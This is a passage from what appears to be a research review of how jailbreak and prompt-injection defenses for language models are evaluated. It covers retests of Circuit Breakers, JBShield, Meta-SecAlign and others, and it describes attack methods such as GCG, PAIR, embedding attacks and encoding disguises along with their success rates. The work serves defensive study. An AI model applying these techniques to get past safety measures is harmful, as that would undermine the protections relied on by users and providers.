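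The contest also shows that a defense's apparent strength depends on the measure used. Of the submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% succeeded without a defense and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. By that measure MELON stopped most attacks, though persistent participants still got through. But the rates per submission are too noisy to rank defenses. On the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard, yet a filter is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. The participants didn't know which version they were facing, and they may have happened to use their best attempts on the defended one.

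### What the twelve results cover

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were built mainly to stop jailbreaks. The other ten defenses mostly address prompt injection, and the retest did not evaluate any filter as a jailbreak defense. The results are good evidence that published evaluations of both kinds of defense have used weak attacks, but they show less about how well jailbreak defenses in general withstand strong ones.

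The selection also left out "plan-then-execute" systems such as CaMeL, a promising family of defenses. In these systems, the model decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted data, so an injection can't add new ones. Nasr and colleagues skipped them because their attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such systems suit only some tasks and make an assistant noticeably less useful. That may well be right, but the exclusion means that the "twelve out of twelve" result covers only defenses they thought their attacks could work against.

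Nasr and colleagues also picked the attack that seemed most likely to work on each defense, and used each original paper's choice of benchmark where they could. This is a sensible way to find out whether a defense can fail but a poor way to rank defenses, and they warn readers against comparing the numbers. A 98% on HarmBench and a 71% on AgentDojo come from different tasks, attackers and definitions of success. Even within AgentDojo, the base model matters a lot, as the column for GPT-5 Mini shows. They believe a larger budget would break that model too, though they didn't test this.

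### Later retests and a reply from defense authors

Other groups have since attacked some of the same defenses, especially Meta-SecAlign, whose model anyone can download. *PISmith* (2026) reports that static attacks rarely worked on the 8-billion-parameter version, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning usually succeeded. In *Claudini* (2026), the best attacks reached a 100% success rate on the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 82% for the strongest existing method tested. *LocalAlign* (2026) found that the defense also weakened on unfamiliar data. On one set of questions about scientific papers, simple attacks without optimization succeeded 45% of the time on average.

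The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the highest ASR against each of several defenses on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and Meta-SecAlign all did well against static attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time. As in the earlier retest, adaptive attacks were more successful than static ones, but these figures are well below 90%. It isn't clear how much of the difference between the two studies comes from weaker attacks and how much from the choice of model and tasks.

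The same pattern appears in a neighboring field. Zloczower and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defenses meant to stop people from removing a model's safety training by further training it on harmful data. Researchers had mostly tested these defenses on fixed attacks. The defenses obscure the route to the harmful behavior but leave the behavior itself in place, a weakness similar to that of the image defenses of 2018.

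*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest reply from the defenders' side. Its lead author, Sizhe Chen, also led the work on StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, and his coauthors include David Wagner, who helped break the image defenses in 2018, and Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack for the 2025 retest. The team accepts that adaptive attacks beat Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. They also rebuilt the search attack, whose code was never released, and had its author confirm their version. On a newer base model, Qwen3.6-27B, the rebuilt attack succeeded on 81.3% of tasks with no special training and on 78.8% with Meta-SecAlign's training. The static attack had shown a large benefit from that training on the same model, succeeding on 26.9% of tasks without it and 2.2% with it.

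Chen, Peng and colleagues trace the failure to two choices in training. Meta-SecAlign learned only from simple, fixed injections. Its training also penalized the model for drifting from its undefended version, even on inputs with an injection, which is where the undefended version behaves badly. SecPO replaces that reference point with the answer the undefended model gives when the injection is absent:

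target(answer | input with injection) = undefended model(answer | same input without injection)

It also trains on stronger attacks, which a search finds by making 240 attempts per example against the model as it learns. On Llama-3.1-8B, with a different benchmark, training on the stronger attacks cut the search attack's ASR from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new reference point cut it further to 12.3%. This fits earlier results for images, where adversarial training could help if the attacks were made for the current model, but a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection against new ones.

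On AgentDojo, the full method reduced the search attack's ASR to 8.8% (7 of 80 tasks), with no noticeable loss on ordinary work. This is the best result so far for a defense from this line of research, and the team tested it with kinds of attack they had excluded from training. However, the defenders ran the test themselves and included no human attackers, who did very well in the 2025 contest. Chen, Peng and colleagues write that stronger attacks may still defeat the model and that they do not consider prompt injection solved.

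### The dispute over the attacker's budget

The main objection to the 2025 retest is that it gave the attacker too much access to the target. Real attackers pay for their queries, and a provider can slow them down or close their accounts. For these reasons, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fair ASR* that treating access as unlimited misrepresents attacks on commercial models. A defense that makes attacks ten times as expensive may also be well worth having, even if it stops none of them.

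Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defense works at all, and left measuring how hard it is to break for later research. They accept that a defense can rely on being hard to break, but only if breaking it is beyond current technology. They also grant that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

The paper's own data weaken the objection more than this argument does. The search attack could make up to 800 attempts but seldom needed that many. When it succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first success took a median of 13 queries. With the defenses in the table, the median on that model ranged from 14 for the two prompting methods to 46 for PIGuard. For Meta-SecAlign, it was 37. These medians leave out the scenarios where the attack failed, so they understate how many queries it takes to beat the stronger defenses. Even so, a few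 dozen tries are often enough, which a reader would hardly guess from a near-zero ASR in a paper.

Limiting attackers to a few calls doesn't protect the models in jailbreak tests either. He and colleagues compared eleven existing attacks with the same limit on calls to the target. The best attack depended on the limit. On Llama-3.1-8B, one method led another by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but after a hundred calls the second led by 96.0% to 91.5%. The most efficient attack used about four calls per request and succeeded on 98.7% of requests, averaged over five models. An attack the team developed reached 85% on GPT-5 with at most 20 calls. Banning an account after its twentieth suspicious prompt would be too late to stop most of those requests.

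Bans also have limits. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) concerns defenses that degrade a model's answers so that competitors can't train on them, but the same dispute arises there. How effective such a defense looks depends directly on how many queries the evaluators allow, and an attacker can get more queries by paying for a higher tier or using several accounts. If a defense's model is public, the attacker can also practice on a local copy, where no provider counts queries.

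What the objection does establish is that a single ASR leaves out something important. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that used up the whole budget, and proposes giving less credit to slower successes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars an attacker would spend to find one jailbreak that works on a set share of the requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. *TRACE* (2026) divides the attacker's average spending per request by the ASR, which gives the cost per successful jailbreak, and then compares defended and undefended models:

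cost per success = average spending per request ÷ ASR

robustness index = cost per success with the defense ÷ cost per success without it

This measure includes the money spent on failed attacks, which an average over successful attacks leaves out, and the difference can be large. Chen, Peng and colleagues report that SecPO raised the mean cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90, and the mean number of queries from 109 to 227. If each failed attack used all 800 of its attempts, the attacker used roughly 300 queries per success before SecPO training and about 8,600 after it. That is more than a 25-fold increase, while the mean number of queries over successful attacks alone roughly doubled.

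Anyone can therefore defend a method by citing the cost per successful attack, but that figure is meaningful only if the attacker adapts to the defense. A static attack that never succeeds would give an infinite cost per success, as it would have for GPT-5 Mini with no defense. Adaptive testing is no longer very expensive. Chen, Peng and colleagues put the cost of running all 80 AgentDojo tasks, at 800 attempts each, below $200 with cheaper attack models.

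## Circuit Breakers: a strong attack run with weak settings

Circuit Breakers is one of the jailbreak defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025, but two other researchers had already found a serious problem with its evaluation by July 2024. The original paper avoided the most common mistake, testing only with ready-made prompts, because it also used white-box attacks. However, it ran one of those attacks with poor settings, so the attack's failures looked like robustness.

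### How the defense works

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but if an attack gets past the refusal, the model can still write the harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that ability. Their training changes the activations the model computes while writing harmful text, so that its output turns into gibberish.

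The training uses two collections of text. One contains harmful requests and answers that a model without safety training wrote, and the other contains mostly ordinary conversations. A frozen copy of the original model supplies activations for comparison. On harmful text, training pushes the new activations away from the original ones:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine(original activations, new activations))

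The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, which is where the push stops. On harmless text, training keeps the activations where they were:

retention loss = distance(original activations, new activations)

At step t of T, the training minimizes a weighted sum of the two, where α is a constant:

α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + (αt/2T) × retention loss

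It therefore starts by working only on the harmful text and ends by weighting both equally. The process takes 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one processor.

Zou and colleagues call the method attack-agnostic. They reason that a harmful answer depends on the same activations no matter which prompt produced it, so a defender who disrupts those activations doesn't need to anticipate the prompt.

### The original tests

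The Circuit Breakers paper tested two open models with nine attacks on requests from HarmBench. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, with and without Circuit Breakers (CB).

| Attack | What the attacker does | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B + CB | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B + CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Sends the plain request | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Manual | Uses jailbreaks that people wrote | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
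| AutoDAN | Has a program generate readable prompts | 93.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T | Reuses prompts that a program found on another model | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | Has a language model revise the prompt after each answer | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | Searches for a suffix using gradients | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Multilingual | Translates the request | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
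| Prefilling | Writes the first words of the model's answer | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embedding | Changes the numbers that represent the prompt | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| RepE | Changes the model's activations directly | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |

The input embedding attack matters most here. A language model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. GCG has to choose tokens from the model's vocabulary, while an embedding attack can set these numbers to any values, including ones that match no text. Zou and colleagues treat such attacks as a stand-in for the worst case, so success rates of only 15.7% and 9.6% were some of the best evidence that the defense had removed the harmful behavior itself.

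### The retest

Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler repeated the embedding attack on the two defended models released by Zou and colleagues, with three changes to how it ran.

| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral-7B + CB | Llama-3-8B + CB |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Different optimizer and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with several outputs per attack | 100% | 100% |

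**The optimizer.** The attack changes the embeddings in small steps, and the optimizer determines each step. If the steps are too small, the attack runs out of time before it succeeds, and if they are too large, it overshoots. Schwinn and Geisler found the original attack was very sensitive to this setting, so they switched to another standard optimizer.

This kind of search makes small changes to improve the input it starts with. If that input is poor, the search can get stuck where no small change helps, even though other inputs would work.

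The attack optimizes only the opening of the answer. After writing that opening, a model with Circuit Breakers may turn to gibberish on one try but continue coherently on another. An evaluator who looks at a single output will therefore miss many successes that a real attacker could get by trying again.

The first two changes required no extra computation, and Schwinn and Geisler did not tune their settings. Anyone evaluating the defense could have made the same changes.

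The 100% figures aren't directly comparable with the original results for the undefended models, because those models weren't sampled several times per attack. In the middle row, which is a fairer comparison, Circuit Breakers still stopped over 40% of the attacks, a real benefit but much less than the original paper reported. The last row shows that the models could still produce the harmful content.

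### Why the low rate was a warning sign

Every text suffix corresponds to some set of embeddings, so an attacker who controls the embeddings can do everything a text attacker can do with a suffix of the same length, and much more. If the changes are unlimited, the attack should nearly always succeed. The same is true for images, where an attacker who can change every pixel can swap in a different picture. A low success rate for an unconstrained attack usually means that the attack's search is failing.

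Even an unconstrained attack would fail if a defense had really erased the harmful knowledge from a model, because no input could bring it out. Zou and colleagues claimed something close to this, so they had a reason to expect low attack success rates, but an attack whose search was failing would have produced them too.

The original results already contained two signs that the embedding attack wasn't working well. On Mistral with Circuit Breakers, PAIR and TAP-T did better than it, even though both only send text. On Llama-3 with no added defense, it failed on about a fifth of the requests. Athalye and colleagues had listed both signs in their 2018 study of image defenses: black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, and unlimited attacks with a success rate below 100%.

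Under-tuned attacks also led researchers to overestimate the robustness of image classifiers. *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts how Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to choose, and ran it on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, they measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues still blame unverified attack code and uneven computing budgets for false confidence in defenses. There is no equally dependable standard attack for language models. Nasr and colleagues describe even their own automated attacks as less reliable than the usual ones for images.

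### How much the settings matter

Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, ran an embedding attack on Llama-3-8B with six configurations. They varied the learning rate (step size), the starting text and the stopping point of the search. The ASR ranged from 27% to 54% against Circuit Breakers and from 54% to 98% against the undefended model.

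The 54% in both ranges comes from the same configuration. An evaluator who used only that configuration would have concluded that Circuit Breakers did nothing, although the defense halved the average ASR across the six configurations, from 77% to 39%. The configuration was the least effective of the six against the undefended model and the most effective against the defended one. It is therefore risky to tune an attack on an undefended model and reuse the settings against a defended one.

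The settings can also change which defense looks better. Simko and colleagues used a stricter judge to compare Circuit Breakers with RepBend, a later defense built on the same idea. With one configuration, the attack succeeded 20% of the time against RepBend and 2% against Circuit Breakers. With another, it succeeded 2% of the time against RepBend and 12% against Circuit Breakers.

To fix this, they ran all six configurations on each of 41 requests and kept the most harmful answer. The ASR rose to 90% against Circuit Breakers and 100% against the undefended model, though the Circuit Breakers figure was only 29% under the stricter judge, which gives less credit to incoherent answers. Their own defenses did better than Circuit Breakers, but the embedding attack still succeeded on at least 66% of requests under the more lenient judge. They add that more configurations and attempts might raise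 the rates further.

### Attacks that use only text

The embedding attack may not matter for a commercial chatbot, whose users can only send text. Zou and colleagues agree that it is an "unrealistically strong" threat model. Even for an open model it isn't the most practical attack, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. The attack is more useful as a measuring tool, which leaves the question of whether someone typing a prompt can also exploit the weakness it revealed.

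Circuit Breakers at first seemed to resist GCG-style suffixes. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a program that generates large numbers of these suffixes and was built to attack the ordinary Llama-2-7B. When tried on a version with Circuit Breakers, it succeeded on none of 100 requests in one test and 10 of 520 in another. However, nobody had adapted the suffixes to the defense.

Attacks with better objectives succeeded much more often. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) added a term to the search objective that works against the model's tendency to refuse. Their attack succeeded 25% of the time against Circuit Breakers, compared with 2.5% for ordinary GCG.

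Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, changed what the search tries to achieve. Ordinary GCG looks for the prompt that maximizes

P(fixed opening of a compliant answer | prompt)

This is a poor guide to success, because a model can begin with the desired words and then write something harmless. Circuit Breakers trains models to do almost exactly that. Geisler and colleagues instead sample whole answers during the search, have a judge score them, and maximize

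expected harmfulness of the answer, given the prompt

This raised GCG's ASR against Circuit Breakers from 2% to 50%. Simko and colleagues got only 14% when they ran the same attack with its basic configuration on 80 requests, and they note that the answers often degenerate into stuttering. The attack's results also depend on its settings, so the 50% is best read as what it can reach.

The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues, which reached 100% in October 2025, also used only text. These studies differ in their requests and attack budgets, so their results aren't strictly comparable. But the best reported result for a text attack rose from 7.5% on Llama-3 to 100% in sixteen months, while the defense stayed the same.

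Combining attacks can also make them more effective. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) tested Circuit Breakers against an attack that exploits a feature for forcing a model's output into a set format. It found the defense useful against this attack alone, but much less so when the attacker also used a jailbreak prompt.

### What the release of the models made possible

Most of these retests depended on the code and weights that Zou and colleagues published. Schwinn and Geisler attacked the released models, as did Simko and colleagues. The *AmpleGCG-Plus* team used the released training code to apply Circuit Breakers to a different model. If the defense had stayed private, the 9.6% might still be the best available estimate.

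The release also let others check how often the defense makes a model refuse harmless requests. Zou and colleagues had found that Circuit Breakers raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on 500 harmless requests from real ChatGPT conversations. Within days of the release, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a blog post from the research group Confirm Labs, reported a rise from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound suspicious. The two results are compatible because the prompts are so different. Still, part of the defense's success against attacks may come from refusing more borderline prompts.

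Confirm Labs also reported that the defended model was moderately vulnerable when the attack targeted a different opening to the answer. In the online discussion of *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, one critic objected that this test used a single request, and argued that making GCG take four times as many runs would already be a strong result for a defense. A co-author of the post replied that the successful opening was only the fourth one tried, but also called Circuit Breakers a major step forward and thought it generalized better than most defenses. Another commenter pointed to a report that someone had jailbroken Cygnet, a more heavily defended model from the same team, in three hours. In the original paper, Cygnet had scored 7.9% on the embedding attack and 0.0% on every other test.

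Zou and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the retest by Schwinn and Geisler. The version they presented in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, still gives 15.7% and 9.6% for the embedding attack. In the conference's checklist, they state that they provide no error bars but ran extensive experiments with many diverse attacks. Testing such a variety of attacks is a strength of the paper, but it couldn't show that one of them was badly tuned.

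## JBShield: a defense tested on attacks its authors made

Zou and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers with attacks that other researchers had designed, one of which was badly tuned. In many other papers, the researchers who propose a defense also produce the attack prompts. They run published attacks on an undefended model, keep the resulting prompts, use some of them to set up the defense and test it on the rest. JBShield, a detector presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, is a useful example because the paper documents its data thoroughly.

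### Why this is a weak test

When one team makes all the prompts, the ones it holds back for testing closely resemble the ones it used to build the defense, because both come from the same attack programs with the same settings. Some even share a template. A detector can therefore score well by recognizing patterns specific to those programs. Arp and colleagues would call this data snooping, since a company running a chatbot doesn't have a labelled sample of the attack it will face. Splitting the prompts at random doesn't help because both sets still come from the same source.

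The authors' incentives make this worse. Every attack that works makes their paper harder to publish, and they decide how long to keep trying. This can bias the result even if nobody cheats. If an attack succeeds, they improve the defense and test it again, but if it fails, they are likely to stop testing. They also choose the attack's settings. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that minor software choices alone moved GCG's success rate on one model between 71% and 85%.

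### What JBShield measures

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a language model represents abstract concepts as directions in its internal activations. It looks for one direction, the toxic concept, that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and another, the jailbreak concept, that separates jailbreak prompts from harmful requests stated plainly. Translated into words for the open model Mistral-7B, the toxic concept gave "caution" and "warning", while the jailbreak concept often gave "sure" and "yes". The paper concludes that the model still registers the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but that the prompt adds a second signal that overrides it.

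To find the toxic direction, they pair harmful and harmless prompts at random, subtract the activations at the last token of one from those of the other, and take the direction that accounts for most of the differences. The jailbreak direction comes from pairs of jailbreak and plain harmful prompts. A new prompt then gets two scores:

toxic score = cosine(prompt's activations − average harmless activations, toxic direction)

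jailbreak score = cosine(prompt's activations − average harmful activations, jailbreak direction)

JBShield computes each score at the model layer where the two groups of prompts differ most. It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. For flagged prompts, a second component adds the toxic direction to the model's activations and subtracts the jailbreak direction, so that the model gives a safe answer.

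### Where the attacks came from

The team assembled 32,600 jailbreak prompts from nine kinds of attack on five open models. They took one kind, jailbreaks that people had shared online, from a public collection. They generated the other eight themselves with default settings, because they knew of no public collection that was large and varied enough. Those eight include GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, as well as simple disguises such as translating the request into Zulu or encoding it in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits.

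For each kind of attack, Zhang and colleagues calibrated the detector on 30 jailbreak prompts, 30 harmful prompts and 30 harmless ones, then tested it on other prompts of the same kind of attack. Its average detection accuracy was 95%.

Some of these tests were very easy. Every Base64 prompt, for example, uses the same instruction and changes only the encoded request. A simpler detector that only compared a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmless and harmful prompts had a perfect F1 score on Base64 for all five models. On GCG, that detector scored between 0 and 0.04 for four of the five models, while JBShield scored at least 0.86 for all five. The two concepts therefore improve detection of GCG prompts, but JBShield's near-perfect results on Base64 are not evidence that they help.

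The team also chose the number of calibration prompts, 30, by comparing detection results on Mistral-7B, then included the scores for that number in the main results. Arp and colleagues call this biased parameter selection. The number of prompts made little difference for most attacks, but on PAIR the F1 score was 0.18 with ten prompts and 0.86 with 30.

A more serious problem is that JBShield has a separate jailbreak direction for each kind of attack. Derya and Sunar point out in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) that this assumes the defender knows which kind is coming, whereas real prompts arrive without a label. A company could run all nine versions and block a prompt if any of them flags it, but this would block more harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues measured an average false-positive rate of 2% on harmless prompts that sound suspicious. Nine independent detectors with that rate would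 together block about 17% of such prompts. The real figure would probably be lower, since the nine versions share many components.

Zhang and colleagues did test JBShield on attacks that differed from the ones used to calibrate it. On Mistral-7B, accuracy mostly stayed above 84%. The exception was Puzzler, an attack that only hints at the harmful request, where the F1 score fell below 0.2. This is decent evidence that the detector can recognize unfamiliar attacks that weren't designed to evade it.

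### The adaptive test behind the 0%

Zhang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which many defense papers don't. They modified the search objectives of three automated attacks (AutoDAN, GCG and LLM-Fuzzer) to also weaken the toxic concept and strengthen the jailbreak concept, the reverse of what JBShield's second component does. With 50 prompts per model, all three attacks had an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B. The highest rates on other models were 18% on Vicuna-7B and 14% on Mistral-7B.

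The results contain a warning sign similar to those in the Circuit Breakers paper. In a separate test, the team ran ordinary GCG against models protected by the full defense, and it succeeded 36% of the time on Mistral-7B and 18% on Vicuna-7B. The adaptive version of GCG managed only 14% and 0%. An attacker who knows about a defense should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the new objective may have made the search worse. The comparison isn't exact, because the paper describes the adaptive attacks as aimed at the second component in one place and reports them as a test of the detector in another. (It also gives the average for the AutoDAN version as 0.4%, while its own figures for the five models average 3.6%.)

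Other researchers could not easily look into this. Derya and Sunar note that the paper doesn't spell out the objective and that they found no public code for it. Zhang and colleagues released code for the conference's reproducibility check, but the adaptive result was not among the three main claims listed for verification.

### The retest

Derya and Sunar published their retest in May 2026. They attacked Llama-3-8B with full access to the model and the defense and optimized their attack against both the model and the detector. They mostly used requests from HarmBench and kept the judge from the original paper. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was harmful and the detector had not flagged the prompt. They calibrated JBShield on GCG prompts, the kind closest to their own attack, which gave the defense an advantage it would rarely have in practice.

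| Attack on Llama-3-8B | ASR against the detector | ASR against the full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized against the model only | 1.0–6.1% | Not reported |
| Optimized against the model and the detector | 40.6–53.4% (average 46.2%) | 23.5–30.7% |
| The same, with JBShield recalibrated on 10 to 50 prompts of each type | 43.6–64.1% | 26.4–38.0% |

The percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate prompt, between 4 and 12 of every 100 in the middle row. Counting those as failed attacks lowers the average success rate against the detector from 46.2% to about 43%, and the best from 53.4% to 47%, both still far above 0%. The attack used only about 40 of the 600 allowed search steps on average.

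For the recalibration test, Derya and Sunar ran the attack from scratch each time. The bottom row therefore shows that an attacker can find new prompts after the defender recalibrates, but it doesn't show that the old ones keep working. The retest covers one model and one style of attack. It doesn't contradict the original results for standard attacks, since ordinary GCG failed to evade JBShield in these experiments too.

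### The replacement defense has the same weakness

Derya and Sunar also propose a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's activations align with a direction associated with refusing, at the last five tokens in each of three layers, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. RTV flags a prompt if those numbers are unusual compared with both harmless and plain harmful prompts. This is a clear improvement on JBShield because calibration needs no jailbreak examples, so the defender doesn't have to guess which attack is coming.

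RTV detected all 164 prompts they had generated against JBShield, at a false-positive rate of 5%. But they designed RTV after studying the traces that this attack leaves in the model's activations, so RTV was likely to catch most of them. Of the nine kinds of attack in the JBShield paper, RTV caught every prompt from five, but only 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR.

They then built two adaptive attacks on RTV, again with full knowledge of the defense. The better one had an ASR of 7% and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. That factor depends partly on the 600-step limit, because every failed search runs to that limit. Successful searches took 181 steps on average, which suggests that a higher limit alone wouldn't help the attack much.

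A different attack might, though. Derya and Sunar's first attack on JBShield ignored the detector and peaked at 6.1%. They kept working and reached 53.4%. If they had stopped at the first design, JBShield would have looked about as strong as RTV does now. They had more reason to keep working against someone else's defense than against RTV, their own.

The 7% would be more convincing if another team had tried to beat RTV, with the code available and more than one model to attack. Derya and Sunar tested it only on Llama-3-8B, and say they will release the code after peer review. An adaptive version of PAIR seems the obvious next test, given how many ordinary PAIR prompts RTV misses. Derya and Sunar also suggest testing attacks on the embeddings, since earlier researchers used such attacks to beat related detectors. It would also help to run their own attack on a deliberately weakened RTV, such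 as one that reads a single layer. If the attack failed there too, the 7% would be better evidence that the attack is weak than that RTV is strong.

### Two more defenses from 2026

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, make several copies of a prompt, scramble some characters or words in each, and then repair the copies by paraphrasing or correcting them. The model answers every copy, and the system refuses if at least half of the answers are refusals. The "guarantee" is a theorem about this vote. With N copies, the system refuses with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the chance α that the model refuses any single copy satisfies

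α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) ÷ 2N)

With ten copies and a target of 95%, α must be at least 89%. The theorem therefore guarantees a refusal only for prompts the model would already refuse most of the time after scrambling and repair. An attacker will look for prompts where α is low, and the theorem doesn't limit how many of those exist.

For the main test, the team ran GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo (which combines several jailbreak strategies) on undefended models, then sent the resulting prompts to the defended ones. They ran only PAIR adaptively, reasoning that the defense provides no gradients and so only black-box attacks can adapt to it. However, Athalye and colleagues had shown in 2018 how to approximate missing gradients in image defenses, and Nasr and colleagues' search attack doesn't need gradients.

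*Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from largely the same team, describes a detector that adds noise to a prompt's embeddings and looks for a disturbance that makes the model refuse. If it finds one within a set number of tries, it treats the prompt as a jailbreak. To speed up the search, the team recorded which disturbances worked on 30 prompts, six from each of five attacks. They then tested the detector on the same five attacks. The overlap matters less here than for JBShield, because the detector searches randomly when the known disturbances fail.

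The table shows the ASR in percent for both defenses and uses the stronger version of Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing. In the static tests, the attack prompts came from the undefended model.

| Defense | Model | PAIR, static | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN-Turbo, static | AutoDAN-Turbo, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing | Vicuna-7B | 20 | 22 | 38 | Not run |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing | Llama-2-7B | 2 | 2 | 1 | Not run |
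| Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing | Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 12 | 38 | Not run |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 | 16 | 31 | Not run |
| Re-Triggering Safeguards | Vicuna-13B | 0 | 2 | 26 | 33 |
| Re-Triggering Safeguards | Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 | 10 | 17 |
| Re-Triggering Safeguards | Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 29 | 30 |

Against Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing, the adaptive attack was less effective than static AutoDAN-Turbo on three of the four models, so a reader who took the adaptive column as the worst case would underestimate the risk. AutoDAN-Turbo can be run adaptively, as the team did in the second paper.

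Lin and colleagues report their most impressive results against two attacks that rely on random search, which succeeded 85% to 98% of the time without a defense and at most 11% with theirs, but they never ran either attack adaptively. They say they adapted PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo to the defended model but don't explain how. The small difference between the static and adaptive results could mean that the defense is robust, or that the attacker learned little about it beyond whether each attempt worked.

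### R2D2 and training on a single attack

The same problem can arise when attacks are part of a model's training. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the HarmBench requests and R2D2, a training method that keeps a pool of 180 GCG attack prompts. At each of 500 training steps, R2D2 improves eight of the prompts against the current model and trains the model to resist them.

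GCG then succeeded against the trained model only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model. But the model was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, so 5.9% is a poor estimate of how it would handle others. R2D2 also helped against all the other attacks the team tested, but it helped less against some, and the team suggested training on several different attacks at once. A fairer test uses kinds of attack that were not used in training, as the SecPO tests did.

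### What authors' own tests are good for

Authors should still attack their own defenses. They know best which assumptions the system depends on, and they can attack it before anyone else has the code. The retest of JBShield appeared 15 months after the original paper, and most defenses probably never get one, so many would have no adaptive evaluation without their authors' tests. The adaptive test of MTK, the detector based on a model's internal activations, also came from its authors. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic attacks, but then invited outsiders to try to break them.

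Authors' tests of their own defense are most believable when the attack succeeds, because that result goes against their interest. The 18% that Zhang and colleagues reported on Vicuna-7B is solid evidence of a weakness, while their 0% on Llama-3-8B needed an independent check. They made such checks easier by releasing their attack prompts. Derya and Sunar used those prompts to test RTV and found that it misses 42% of PAIR prompts.

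## Prompt classifiers that recognized the dataset instead of the attack

Zhang and colleagues generated most of the attacks they used to test JBShield. Other researchers avoid that problem by training and testing their detectors on public collections of prompts, but each collection has its own format, length and topics, and many contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. A detector can then score well by learning which collection a prompt came from, much as Arp and colleagues' Android classifier partly learned to tell app stores apart.

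### How a detector learns the source

Suppose a team collects 1,000 jailbreaks from an online forum, mostly long stories, and 1,000 short, harmless trivia questions. A detector that flags every prompt of more than 100 words might catch 98% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flag 1% of the questions. Splitting the 2,000 prompts at random into training and test sets doesn't reveal that the detector only measures length, because both sets contain long jailbreaks and short questions. A chatbot company using this detector would miss two-line jailbreaks and block users who paste in a long email.

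If each dataset contains only attacks or only harmless prompts, any clue that identifies the dataset also reveals the correct label. A trained classifier can combine many such clues, including ones a person wouldn't notice.

### Testing on datasets the detector has never seen

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters using 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. Plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password all counted as attacks. Fomin merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, of which six contained only attacks, five only harmless prompts and six both. The detectors were linear probes, simple classifiers that label a prompt using a weighted sum of a model's internal activations.

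The test is called leave-one-dataset-out, and it works as follows:

1. Set aside one dataset, such as AdvBench.
2. Train a new probe on all the others.
3. Run that probe on AdvBench and record its scores.
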